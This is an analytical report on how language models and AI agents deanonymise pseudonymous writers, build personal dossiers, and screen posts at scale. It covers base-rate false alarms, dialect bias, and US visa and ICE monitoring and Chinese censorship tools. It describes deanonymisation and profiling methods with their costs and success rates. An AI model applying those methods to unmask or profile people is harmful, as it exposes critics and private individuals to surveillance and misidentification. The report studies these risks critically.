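The true positive rate (TPR) is the recall. The false match rate (FMR) is how often the method picks the wrong account for someone who has one. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often it picks an account for someone who has none.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system finds the right account for 45% of the people who have one, picks a wrong account for 0.5% of them, and picks an account for 0.5% of the people who have none. If everyone has an account, 99% of the matches are right. If one person in ten has an account, 90% are right, and if one in a hundred does, only 47% are. The share falls because, as with rare threats, false matches make up more of the results when there are fewer true matches to find.

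Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that when only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method without the tournament still found at least 9% of those matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. For that to be true, the method could wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the users who had no match. The claim may hold, but they tested the method on 5,000 such users, far too few to measure so low a rate. Even if it made no mistakes on those 5,000, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, in which case about 1.5% of its proposed matches would be correct.

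The researchers also argue that error rates measured on their subjects should apply to other people, because a well-calibrated attacker should not guess wrong more often about an average profile. This seems plausible for people who write very little, since the method would decline to guess. It is less obvious for people who resemble many others in the same profession and city.

### An agent on the open web

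An investigator who starts from a post usually has no list of candidates. Lermen and colleagues tested this case by giving an agent a description of a Hacker News user and letting it search the web. The 338 users had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised their posts and removed their names, handles and personal websites, but kept employers, universities and the names of colleagues. The agent correctly identified 226 users, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of its identifications were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At $4, the $113 million contract that bought ICE 180 analysts would pay for about 28 million attempts.

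The agent had a lower success rate on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 people who posted in academic forums, and 9 of 36 who had posted their LinkedIn address to get advice on a CV. Many in the second group wrote about software jobs in general terms, which left little to search for once the researchers had removed the direct identifiers.

All these people had at some point revealed who they were, so they were probably less guarded than others in the rest of their writing. The researchers therefore also tested the agent on people who had been promised some privacy. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 who discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified nine. For two others, it named people whose published careers contradicted the interview, and for the rest it refused or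 gave up. The researchers had no list of the interviewees' real names, so they had to judge the matches themselves.

Scientists are unusually easy to find because a description of a project often leads to a published paper. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews in the same collection, most of them with non-scientists, and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. They used a fairly small model, and a stronger one would probably have found more.

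Those interviews have no answer key either, so Wen and Li had a model write 822 imitation interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The best five of their 15 set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Each model also rated its confidence, and in the six strongest set-ups, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. Two of the best five set-ups used open-weight models, which no company can stop an agency from running.

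The imitation interviews again concern people with a public presence, and Wen and Li warn against reading the result as an estimate for the population. They also found that when an agent had the right name in its search results but gave a different answer, it usually named a specific wrong person, so a stranger can be identified as the author of someone else's words.

### Whether a pseudonym still protects anyone

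Lermen and colleagues conclude that "pseudonymity does not provide meaningful protection online". This is sound advice for somebody who has posted for years under one name about their job, city and hobbies, but it goes further than the evidence as a description of pseudonymous users in general. Recall ranged from 67% for programmers who had published their own names to 2.8% for people who had only talked about films, and the broadest test on real interviews identified about one person in thirty. No study has measured the rate among people who deliberately keep their accounts apart, because researchers can't check the answers without exposing those people.

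Even a low success rate can identify many people if an agency can afford to try everybody. If it tried to identify 100,000 anonymous critics and succeeded 3% of the time, it would have 3,000 names, without needing to know in advance which critics had been careless. It could also keep the posts and try again with next year's model. Pseudonyms never protected anyone from a subpoena ordering the platform to name an account's owner. But a subpoena leaves a record with the platform, while a writer may have no way of finding out about a search of public pages. Removing place names and other obvious clues helps less than writers might hope.

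### Cheaper investigators or better ones

Lermen and colleagues think the change is mainly in cost, because their method relies on the same signals a skilled investigator would notice. The best direct comparison supports this view. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can query online. The agent matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, at one eighteenth of the cost.

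*AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that three experienced investigators answered 88 questions about seven volunteers, using their usual professional tools and AI if they wished. They averaged 55% after about four hours, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16 and 78% for $70, about the price of one hour of an investigator's time. The sample is small, and the investigators could not phone anybody or knock on doors, as they might in a real case.

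The agent's advantage may come partly from how much it can search. Chen and colleagues gave their own agent the names and employers of 30 consenting computer scientists. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected about 96 facts on each person in 21 minutes for less than $3, and 93% of the facts were correct. Human experts found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all of them correct. Paleka and colleagues found that their agent also tried methods few investigators would bother with, such as guessing the addresses of unlisted web pages or working out a time zone from the timestamps on a programmer's code. It found one volunteer's home address encoded in the family's email domain.

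Some newer results are harder to explain by cost. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Iyyer (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no web access or list of suspects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020, which had never been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. Hardly any human reader could do this, however much they were paid, because it requires having read and remembered a great deal of writing by thousands of people.

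A model recognises writers whose work was in its training data, so prolific authors are much more exposed than occasional ones. A username is not a legal name, but it can link a throwaway account to an older one that contains more information about its owner. Lower cost explains most of what the agents did in early 2026, but it no longer explains everything models can do. MIT Technology Review made a related point about identifying a writer's native language, which an ordinary person couldn't do even with plenty of time. An agency that once needed a linguist for this can now have a clerk do it with a model.

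A clerk reading a dossier may not notice its errors. Volunteers in the study by Paleka and colleagues rated their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, according to 爱范儿, yet 97% of them found at least one error. The dossiers were about 12,800 words each, and a false statement is easy to believe among hundreds of true ones. One dossier listed a volunteer's family cat, which had a Facebook account, as the volunteer's sister. Another wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, an error the volunteer said could ruin a career.

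## Errors when millions of posts are screened

A system that screens millions of posts can harm thousands of people at once even if it seldom makes a mistake, whereas a false statement in a dossier mainly harms the person it describes. The number of people harmed by screening depends largely on how rare the system's target is.

### Rare threats and common opinions

Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*, which is the share of posts outside the target category that the system flags by mistake. Among *N* posts, the system makes *rbN* correct flags and *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

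Precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Here it gives the probability that a flagged post is a threat. *N* cancels out, so reading more posts doesn't make each flag less reliable, but it increases the number of false alarms proportionally.

Suppose a million posts contain 10 real threats, and a system catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts. Its maker could truthfully call it 99% accurate, but it would raise about 10,000 false alarms to catch nine or ten threats. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless posts, it would raise more than ten false alarms for every threat it caught. If a system with the same error rates looked for criticism of an agency, and 5% of posts contained some, a far larger share of its flags would be correct.

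| Target | Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags per million posts | False flags per million posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 10 in a million | 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Threats | 10 in a million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Criticism of the agency | 5% | 1% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |

Error rates weaken the case for reading everyone's posts to find threats, but they do little to protect critics of the government. Police can't sensibly question 10,000 people to find ten. An official who wants a list of critics gets one that is mostly right, and may not care much about the 9,500 posts wrongly included.

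The 83% is an overestimate, since models often misread whether a post takes a side at all. With a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%, precision on criticism falls to 42%. But critics tend to post more than once, so the agency could list only people with at least three flags in their last ten posts. If errors were random, it would list 99.8% of people whose ten posts were all critical and 1.2% of people who had posted no criticism. If one person in twenty had posted only criticism and everyone else had posted none, 82% of the people listed would be critics. Counting flags helps much less with threats, because a would-be attacker may post only one.

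Targeted monitoring avoids much of the problem because posts by people already under suspicion are more likely to be threats. If one in a hundred posts by suspects were a threat, about 49% of the flags from the system with the 1% false positive rate would be correct.

### The vetting pilots at the Department of Homeland Security

After the December 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, 25 senators asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to check more applicants' social media for links to terrorism. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides applications for residence and citizenship, started one pilot that month and another in April 2016. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) started its own in August. *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (DHS OIG, 2017), a report by the department's internal watchdog,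 reviewed all three.

In the April pilot, applicants volunteered their usernames and USCIS ran them through a tool from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. The accounts the tool returned didn't always belong to the applicants, so officers had to check the results by hand. USCIS concluded that the tool was "not a viable option" for automated screening and that manual review was better at finding accounts.

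DHS OIG mainly objected that nobody had defined success. USCIS had never decided how reliable the tool's matches needed to be. In the earlier pilot, it had counted the applicants with confirmed accounts but had no standard for judging the result. ICE had chosen some things to measure but had no plan for using the data. The published review blacks out the counts, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate.

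Other internal assessments cast doubt on whether the information was useful. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, compiled several of them in *Collection of Social Media Identifier(s) on Immigration Forms* (2025), which opposes further collection. DHS acknowledged that in a 2016 pilot it denied no immigration benefits "solely or primarily" because of what it found on social media. In the refugee pilots, accounts "did not yield clear, articulable links to national security concerns", even for applicants whom other checks had flagged as potential threats. In April 2021, the White House budget office refused a DHS request to collect social media names, partly because the department hadn't shown they were of practical use.

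That same month, intelligence officials were emailing about the State Department's rule that visa applicants must list their social media accounts. The National Counterterrorism Center had found that the account names had "very little impact" on the accuracy of screening. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, sued to get the emails. Its *State Department Rule Requiring Visa Applicants to Register Their Social Media Handles* reports that one official worried this wording would make the names look useless, and that the group discussed "recrafting the language". Also in 2021, DHS lawyers reviewed the work of agents who had searched social media and other open sources for emerging threats, and found that it had produced "information of limited value", according to Just Security.

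All these assessments predate capable language models. A model could probably have matched accounts to applicants better, and requiring applicants to list their accounts removes most of that problem. But no model can find a plot in an account that doesn't mention one, and applicants who know that officials will read their posts have good reason not to mention one. The government has apparently published no evaluation that would show whether its newer vetting programmes get better results.

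### False alarms in schools

Some of the best public data on false alarms comes from American schools. Thousands of them use software to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. One of the main products, Gaggle, looks for signs that students may hurt themselves or others. Press accounts describe it as artificial intelligence or machine learning and don't mention language models.

Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that the monitoring software Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, according to records obtained by the Associated Press. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms triggered by homework. Gaggle also deleted a photography class's pictures because it had detected nudity, and students had to produce backup copies to show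 that there was none.

Precision in Lawrence was a little over a third, far better than in the threat example. The base rate is probably much higher, because many teenagers are in distress. People had also already checked the alerts. Gaggle says that "trained safety professionals" look for false positives before it contacts a school. According to the AI Incident Database, a lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that outside contractors do this work. The records don't show how many messages Gaggle scanned or how many crises it missed, so they can't be used to calculate its false positive rate or recall.

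AI monitoring in schools can flag a large share of students. In Vancouver, Washington, it flagged nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment, at least once in a year, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At an arts school in the district, the share was about one in four, and one girl there had to see the principal over a mildly violent short story. Polk County, Florida, had far fewer alerts, nearly 500 in four years among more than 100,000 students, but they led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric evaluation.

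Officials in Lawrence say that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If so, many parents would accept several hundred false alarms, most of which presumably end in an awkward talk with a counsellor. But nobody has shown what would have happened without the software. A 2023 report by the research organisation RAND found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, according to Value the Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. One of its authors pointed out that more alerts won't prevent suicides in a school with too few counsellors to respond to them.

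### Whose posts a model misreads

Screening errors affect some groups more than others. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review studies of this disparity in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They cite a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Another team found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults to cope with hostility, and the software scored the insults as if they were sincere.

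Language models show a similar bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, label 20 messages, each written in both standard American and African American English. On average, the models labeled the African American version toxic nine percentage points more often and angry 15 points more often. Eighteen models showed this gap for toxicity and all 19 showed it for anger, although the anger gap was statistically significant for only nine models individually. The messages were artificial, with dialect features added systematically, so the gap may be smaller on real posts.

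Hiding the author's name wouldn't remove this bias. Törnberg found that typically Black names made models call a person aggressive only about one percentage point more often, so dialect seems to matter much more than names. Buying a model from another country is also unlikely to help. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) compared ten models from several regions of the world and found that, in each scenario, at least nine linked African American English with negative adjectives. Models can also miss positive emotions. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini failed to detect joy four times as often in texts with many features of the dialect.

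A small difference between dialects in the false positive rate per post can become a large one when an agency groups flags by author, because people keep writing in the same dialect. With a false positive rate of 5%, a rule that lists anyone with three or more flags in ten posts wrongly lists 1.2% of people. If the rate is 10% for speakers of one dialect, the rule wrongly lists 7% of them, about six times the share.

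Detection is even less accurate in some languages. Sabadin and colleagues, who are affiliated with a company that builds safety systems, tested five open systems in 11 languages. One measure was how often a system scores a hateful statement without slurs above a harmless post that resembles hate, such as one quoting abuse to condemn it. Guessing would score 0.5. Across nine of the languages, a small language model from the Qwen3Guard family averaged 0.65 and a larger one 0.81. The larger model scored only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, hardly better than the small one. The larger model missed 63% of the hateful Arabic statements, compared with 9% in English, and flagged 29% of the harmless Arabic posts. Arabic speakers can therefore have more harmless posts flagged than hateful ones caught. These were small models built to screen requests to chatbots, so a stronger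 model might do better.

The same word can be an insult or a sign of belonging, depending on who uses it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. They compared the systems' labels with those of community members using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and were lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One system, WildGuard, flagged every friendly use. The general-purpose models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old.

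Language models can flag text merely because it mentions a group. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in web text, three models built as safety filters flagged sentences mentioning transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people. In a sample of 500 sentences, two student annotators would have kept 91% of the material that such models flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so the 91% is not the models' overall error rate.

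There is much less evidence on political groups. A good test would show models the same angry post with only the party names swapped, but no large test of this kind seems to be public. CDT warns that an agency could make a tool over-flag one side by selecting its training data to that end. With a language model, an official could get much the same result by rewording the prompt.

### Why human review may not correct the errors

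Agencies and vendors often respond to such findings by promising that a person will check every flag. Suppose a reviewer receives the 10,000 false alarms and nine or ten real threats from the first example, clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the threats. About 500 harmless posts and nine real threats remain flagged, so precision is still under 2%. The reviewer also can't catch threats the system never flagged.

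Few reviewers would stay that careful after hundreds of harmless posts in a row. Even the much smaller number of alerts in Lawrence "inundated" school staff soon after the district started using Gaggle, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district*. The superintendent blamed insufficient training.

People also tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected its mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Clearing a flag properly usually takes extra effort, because the reviewer has to look up the rest of the conversation. A reviewer may also expect more blame for dismissing one real threat than for escalating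 a hundred jokes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions pulled crowdworkers' answers towards the model's own on a deliberately ambiguous task. Experienced analysts might resist better, but the study didn't test any.

Even a careful reviewer may lack the necessary context. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A reviewer who sees only the message has no more information than the model. Reviewers also have biases. In the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was probably in African American English. Telling reviewers about dialect may therefore help.

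Context doesn't help reviewers who aren't free to act on it. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans, and the school's Gaggle software flagged it. Police arrested her that morning and, according to her mother, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Anyone who read the whole chat could have seen that she was joking, but a state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment".

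### How much better models and added context help

Defenders of automated screening can argue that most of these errors come from weak software, and some evidence supports them. In the opioid study by Carpenter and colleagues, GPT-5's five false alarms on "smack" amount to a false positive rate of about 0.09%. If it did equally well on threats, with the same 89% recall, about 1% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 10 in a million. That is about ten times the share in the first example, but there would still be about a hundred false alarms for each threat correctly flagged. The real figure could be better, because most ordinary posts are easier to rule out than tweets selected for an ambiguous word. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably make fewer errors too.

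For half of its flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless posts. An agency would have to check about 300,000 harmless posts by hand and find no false alarms to be reasonably confident that its system was that accurate.

Added instructions help some models and hurt others. When Chance and Chang gave the models definitions of friendly and hostile uses of a slur, the labels from GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, but those from Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most after they added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. But the line lowered ShieldGemma's scores for hostile posts as well as friendly ones, so the model flagged fewer posts of both kinds and became more likely to miss real abuse.

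The Tennessee case suggests that giving a model more of the conversation would address the cause of many errors, but the model would then have to read more of what people write. Sabadin and colleagues, who favour judging messages by their function in a conversation, concede that this approach exposes more ordinary private speech to analysis. To determine that the message about keeping secrets from a mother came from an older brother, for example, the system would have to read the family's other messages.

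## How governments have acted on monitored posts

Flagging a post does its author little direct harm until an official acts on it. In the best-documented cases, the US government has cancelled visas over political speech, ICE has pursued people who post about it, and Chinese police have acted against critics at home and abroad. Only the evidence about China includes the names of particular language models, and much of it consists of unconfirmed claims by the people who said they were using them.

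### Visas and political speech

In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was launching a programme called "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other groups on the US terrorism list. Unnamed officials told the outlet that AI would help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The officials could have meant anything by "AI", from software that matches names across databases to a language model.

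Officials testifying under oath a few months later described a less automated process. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association accused Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others of arresting and deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech. The case went to trial in Boston in July 2025. Peter Hatch ran the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), ICE's investigative arm. He testified that in March his office had formed a "tiger team" of analysts, taken from other duties, to look into protesters. They worked from a list of more than 5,000 people. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. The team wrote reports on 100 to 200 of the people on the list.

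The people behind a private website had therefore selected the people to examine, as a classifier does in an automated system, and the analysts cut that list by a factor of at least 25. None of the steps described required a language model. Because the analysts started from names, their work was closer to targeted monitoring than to mass monitoring, except that joining a protest isn't evidence of a crime.

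HSI's national security division decided which reports to pass to the State Department. John Armstrong, the senior official in the department's Bureau of Consular Affairs, handled the visas, which the department can revoke at its discretion. Permanent residents have stronger protection. Before one could be deported for lawful speech, Rubio had to determine personally that the person's presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest.

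In March 2024, Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, and three other students published an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to calls to divest from Israel. A year later, the State Department approved the revocation of her visa but didn't tell her, to keep ICE's operation secret. Four days later, masked agents in plain clothes arrested her on the street near her home. ICE held her in Louisiana for about six weeks, until a judge ordered her release. Armstrong testified that he had taken part in the decision to revoke her visa, but he denied that the department revoked visas over protected speech. The trial judge rejected that denial.

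Öztürk had signed her article, and Canary Mission had already profiled her. Nobody needed to monitor social media to find her.

It is unclear how many other people lost visas over something they wrote. In late March 2025, Rubio estimated that he had revoked more than 300 visas. In August, the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, about 4,000 of them for crimes and 200 to 300 for what it called support for terrorism. It didn't say how many people in the last group had done more than speak.

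The range of views that could lead the government to refuse or cancel a visa has also grown. Three labour unions are suing to stop what they describe as a joint surveillance programme of the State Department and DHS. UAW, CWA and AFT's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) lists the views that officials have publicly condemned. President Trump warned of "hostile attitudes" towards American citizens, culture, government and founding principles in an executive order of 20 January 2025. Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, wrote that July that officials were working continuously to find and cancel the visas of foreigners who "espouse hatred for America or its people". In August, USCIS, the immigration benefits agency, said it would weigh "anti-Americanism" when deciding applications. The unions' list also includes antisemitism, under a definition whose lead drafter has objected to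 its use against political speech.

These categories are much vaguer than "threatens violence". An officer looking for hostile attitudes to American culture would have to decide whether a complaint about gun laws or a joke about the food counts, and another officer might well decide differently. A language model would always give an answer, but there would be no agreed standard for measuring its errors.

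The unions' list also includes comments that the government sees as rationalising or making light of the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist shot in September 2025. In October, the State Department announced that it had revoked the visas of six foreigners over such comments, and quoted from the comments. This case links posts to penalties more directly than anything in the Boston testimony. But it is not evidence of automated searching, because Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau had asked the public to send him such comments by foreigners.

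The unions allege in a lawsuit that the government also runs "a vast surveillance apparatus" that reads the posts of visa holders and permanent residents, particularly those at universities, with "automated technologies and artificial intelligence". The last phrase would cover keyword software as well as language models.

Meanwhile, checking visa and immigration applicants' social media accounts became routine. In April 2025, USCIS announced that it would treat antisemitic activity on social media as grounds for refusing an application. In December, the State Department extended its rule on public profiles from students and exchange visitors to skilled workers on H-1B visas, and it added further groups in 2026. The UAW, CWA and AFT allege in their complaint that USCIS also requires people already lawfully in the country to disclose their accounts when they apply for benefits such as work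 permits.

An officer who checks a visa applicant's social media accounts already has the applicant's name, passport number and pending application. Refusing a visa attracts much less attention than an arrest. The applicant may never learn which post led to the refusal, and American courts rarely review a consular officer's decision. There seems to be no public count of visa applications refused because of posts.

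### ICE's monitoring of posts about itself

ICE was paying for software to search public posts before Trump returned to office. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023), an internal form that describes a system to the department's privacy staff, ICE's visa units and its Office of Professional Responsibility used a search platform made by the company Giant Oak. That office investigates misconduct by ICE employees and is responsible for their safety.

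ICE's plan to monitor posts about itself isn't entirely new. Baio's *ICE plans to monitor social media for threats and negative comments* reports that the agency asked companies in November 2024 whether they could watch for such posts. In a procurement forecast reproduced in HigherGov's *Internet Based Threat Risk Mitigation and Monitoring Services*, ICE described the work as a follow-on to an existing contract and valued it at $5 million to $10 million.

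In an undated statement of objectives for bidders, ICE cited physical attacks on its facilities and employees' homes. It wanted a contractor to look for threats to its buildings, ordinary staff and at least 12 senior leaders, and to the leaders' families on request. The contractor would report by 11 every morning, even if it found nothing, and include screenshots of threatening posts. The contractor would also rate sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, and count the "total number of negative references to ICE" separately from the number of threats.

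A daily total contains no names, so it needn't harm anyone, and a sudden rise in hostility might help ICE decide when to protect a building. But the contractor was also supposed to identify people whose language had merely "reached a level of concern", produce psychological profiles and look for signs that someone could be violent, including "empathy or affiliation" with a group that has violent tendencies. The Intercept warned that the search could flag people who simply criticise the agency.

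Once the contractor had identified a threat, it had 24 hours to supply a report on the person behind it. The report would contain, where available, the person's full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, phone numbers, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history. If the contractor couldn't identify the person, it would pass on clues such as a photograph, a possible school or possible relatives.

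Some of ICE's requirements seem unrealistic. The agency wanted to know which websites people had visited before they made a threat, but forbade the contractor to enter restricted sources or interact with anyone. The platforms it listed included Vine and StumbleUpon, which had closed years earlier, so the list probably came from an older document. ICE also asked for searches by key term and location, automatic alerts, and facial recognition. None of the listed tasks requires a language model, though a contractor could use one for several.

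ICE finished editing a newer work statement, which sets out a contractor's tasks, on 28 May 2025. A week later, in *Threat Mitigation and Monitoring* (2025), it invited small businesses to describe their abilities in no more than five pages within seven days. The work statement received wide attention only in December 2026, after The Christian Science Monitor published *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’*, an investigation with the University of California, Berkeley.

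According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), the agency's work statement covers Facebook, X, Instagram, Flickr, Snapchat, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Reddit and Pinterest. The contractor was to rate posts about ICE, flag negative references every day, and track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. On 22 September 2025, ICE gave the order, worth up to $8,186,089 over three years, to Amivero, a small company in Virginia. HSToday's *Amivero Secures $15.2M in DHS Contracts for Immigration and Security Operations* confirms the value and describes the work as vulnerability assessments and threat monitoring.

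The average staff is 15 full-time workers, according to contract data. If all 15 read one post a minute for eight hours, they would read about 7,200 posts a day. That is a tiny fraction of what appears on the nine platforms, so software must choose nearly everything they see.

Public descriptions of that software differ. In a privacy assessment approved in August 2025, ICE stated that every tool OPR and HSI use for this work runs searches built on "threat-based keywords", according to YAC News. But *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the programme as one of thousands of AI tools in use across the federal government. Both could be true, since software can find posts by keyword and then rate their tone by some other method. However, a search for threatening words seems unlikely to produce a full count of negative references, since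 most of them presumably contain no threat. ICE may have dropped the count, or the keywords may be broader than their name suggests. The evidence supports the use of keyword searches and unspecified "AI", but doesn't establish that Amivero uses a language model.

ICE has a separate five-year, $5.7 million contract for Zignal Labs software, which the Israeli military and the Pentagon also use, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025).

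The privacy assessment offers little protection to people who write about ICE. OPR may run one-off searches on members of the public, and ICE doesn't directly notify anyone whose posts it collects. According to *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), under the assessment, users can opt out by not posting. They can also restrict who sees their posts, but a friends-only account is of little use to someone who wants to take part in public debate.

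In August, the Wall Street Journal reported that OPR had coordinated much of ICE's campaign against its online critics, according to YAC News. Contractors prepared daily reports and dossiers with much the same personal details as those listed in the statement of objectives. Since the May 2025 work statement, OPR agents have tracked critics to their homes, a hotel and a polling station.

In June 2026, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, an online content creator in New York, while she was working at a polling station. She had published a post identifying Jonathan Ross, the ICE agent who fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agents gave her a written warning and asked her to sign it and delete the post. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had published Ross's home address, which she denies, and she has filed a public records request for the evidence. According to Maxwell,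 she has reportedly not been charged.

If Gonyea did publish the address, agents had a reasonable concern about their colleague's safety, although that doesn't explain why they raised it at a polling station. If she only named him, they asked her to withdraw a fact about a public official's conduct. It isn't certain that the monitoring contract prompted the visit, because nobody has published the report or alert that led agents to her.

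DHS has also sent subpoenas to social media companies to find out who runs certain accounts. It says the subpoenas came from investigations into threats against officers and the publication of their personal details, and has called allegations that it suppresses free speech "categorically FALSE". It reports that since Trump returned to office, assaults on officers have risen by 1,300%, vehicle attacks by 3,200% and death threats by 8,000%.

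Threats against officers are a legitimate reason to read public posts, but the department wouldn't give the annual count behind the figure of an 8,000% increase in death threats when asked. An increase of that size multiplies a number by 81, so it could mean a rise from 2 threats to 162 or from 200 to 16,200, which would call for very different programmes. The figure also can't show how many of the people agents investigated had threatened anyone.

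Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, told the Journal that she had seen "nothing that comes close to true threats". Her clients are probably not typical of the people investigated, since those who made serious threats may be less likely to seek help from a civil liberties group. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer who later worked at the department under President Biden, objected to the scale of the collection, arguing that threats to officers can't justify gathering personal information wholesale.

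DHS denies that it conducts mass surveillance, but that is hard to reconcile with a request to monitor "all social media activities" in real time. However, the work statement shows only what the agency asked for, and 15 people may have delivered far less.

### Chinese monitoring tools and police claims

In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples meant for a language model that would flag anything the Chinese government considers sensitive. The examples include a complaint about rural poverty, a news report about a corrupt member of the Communist Party and a plea for help against police who were extorting entrepreneurs.

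The data sat on an unsecured server, according to AI News. The accompanying instructions resemble ordinary prompts and make politics, social life and the military the "highest priority". Other topics to flag include pollution, labour disputes, satire about current leaders and mentions of Taiwan. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) reports that the scheme has 38 categories, some as harmless as "culture" and "sports", and that the leak is 300 gigabytes. That would be more than two megabytes per example, so the leak probably contains much besides the labelled text.

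A language model could help a censor find posts that a blacklist would miss, such as a description of village poverty that contains no banned words. TechCrunch judged that the leaked dataset's main purpose was censorship, but its exact origin remains unknown, and its existence doesn't prove that any agency used the finished system. A censor can delete a post without knowing who wrote it, and the leak contains no evidence about what happened to the writers.

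Most of the other evidence comes from OpenAI. The company doesn't allow access to ChatGPT from China, but people there reach it through virtual private networks, which hide their location. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that the company had banned. The users had asked ChatGPT to help write sales pitches for a product called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the product would collect posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, and look especially for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

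Another user in the group had ChatGPT debug code that appeared to run the tool. The model most often listed in the code for the analysis was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. This is unusually specific evidence that somebody built a political monitoring tool around a language model. It doesn't prove that they used it, because OpenAI couldn't see whether or where the code ran and couldn't verify the claims about embassies and agents.

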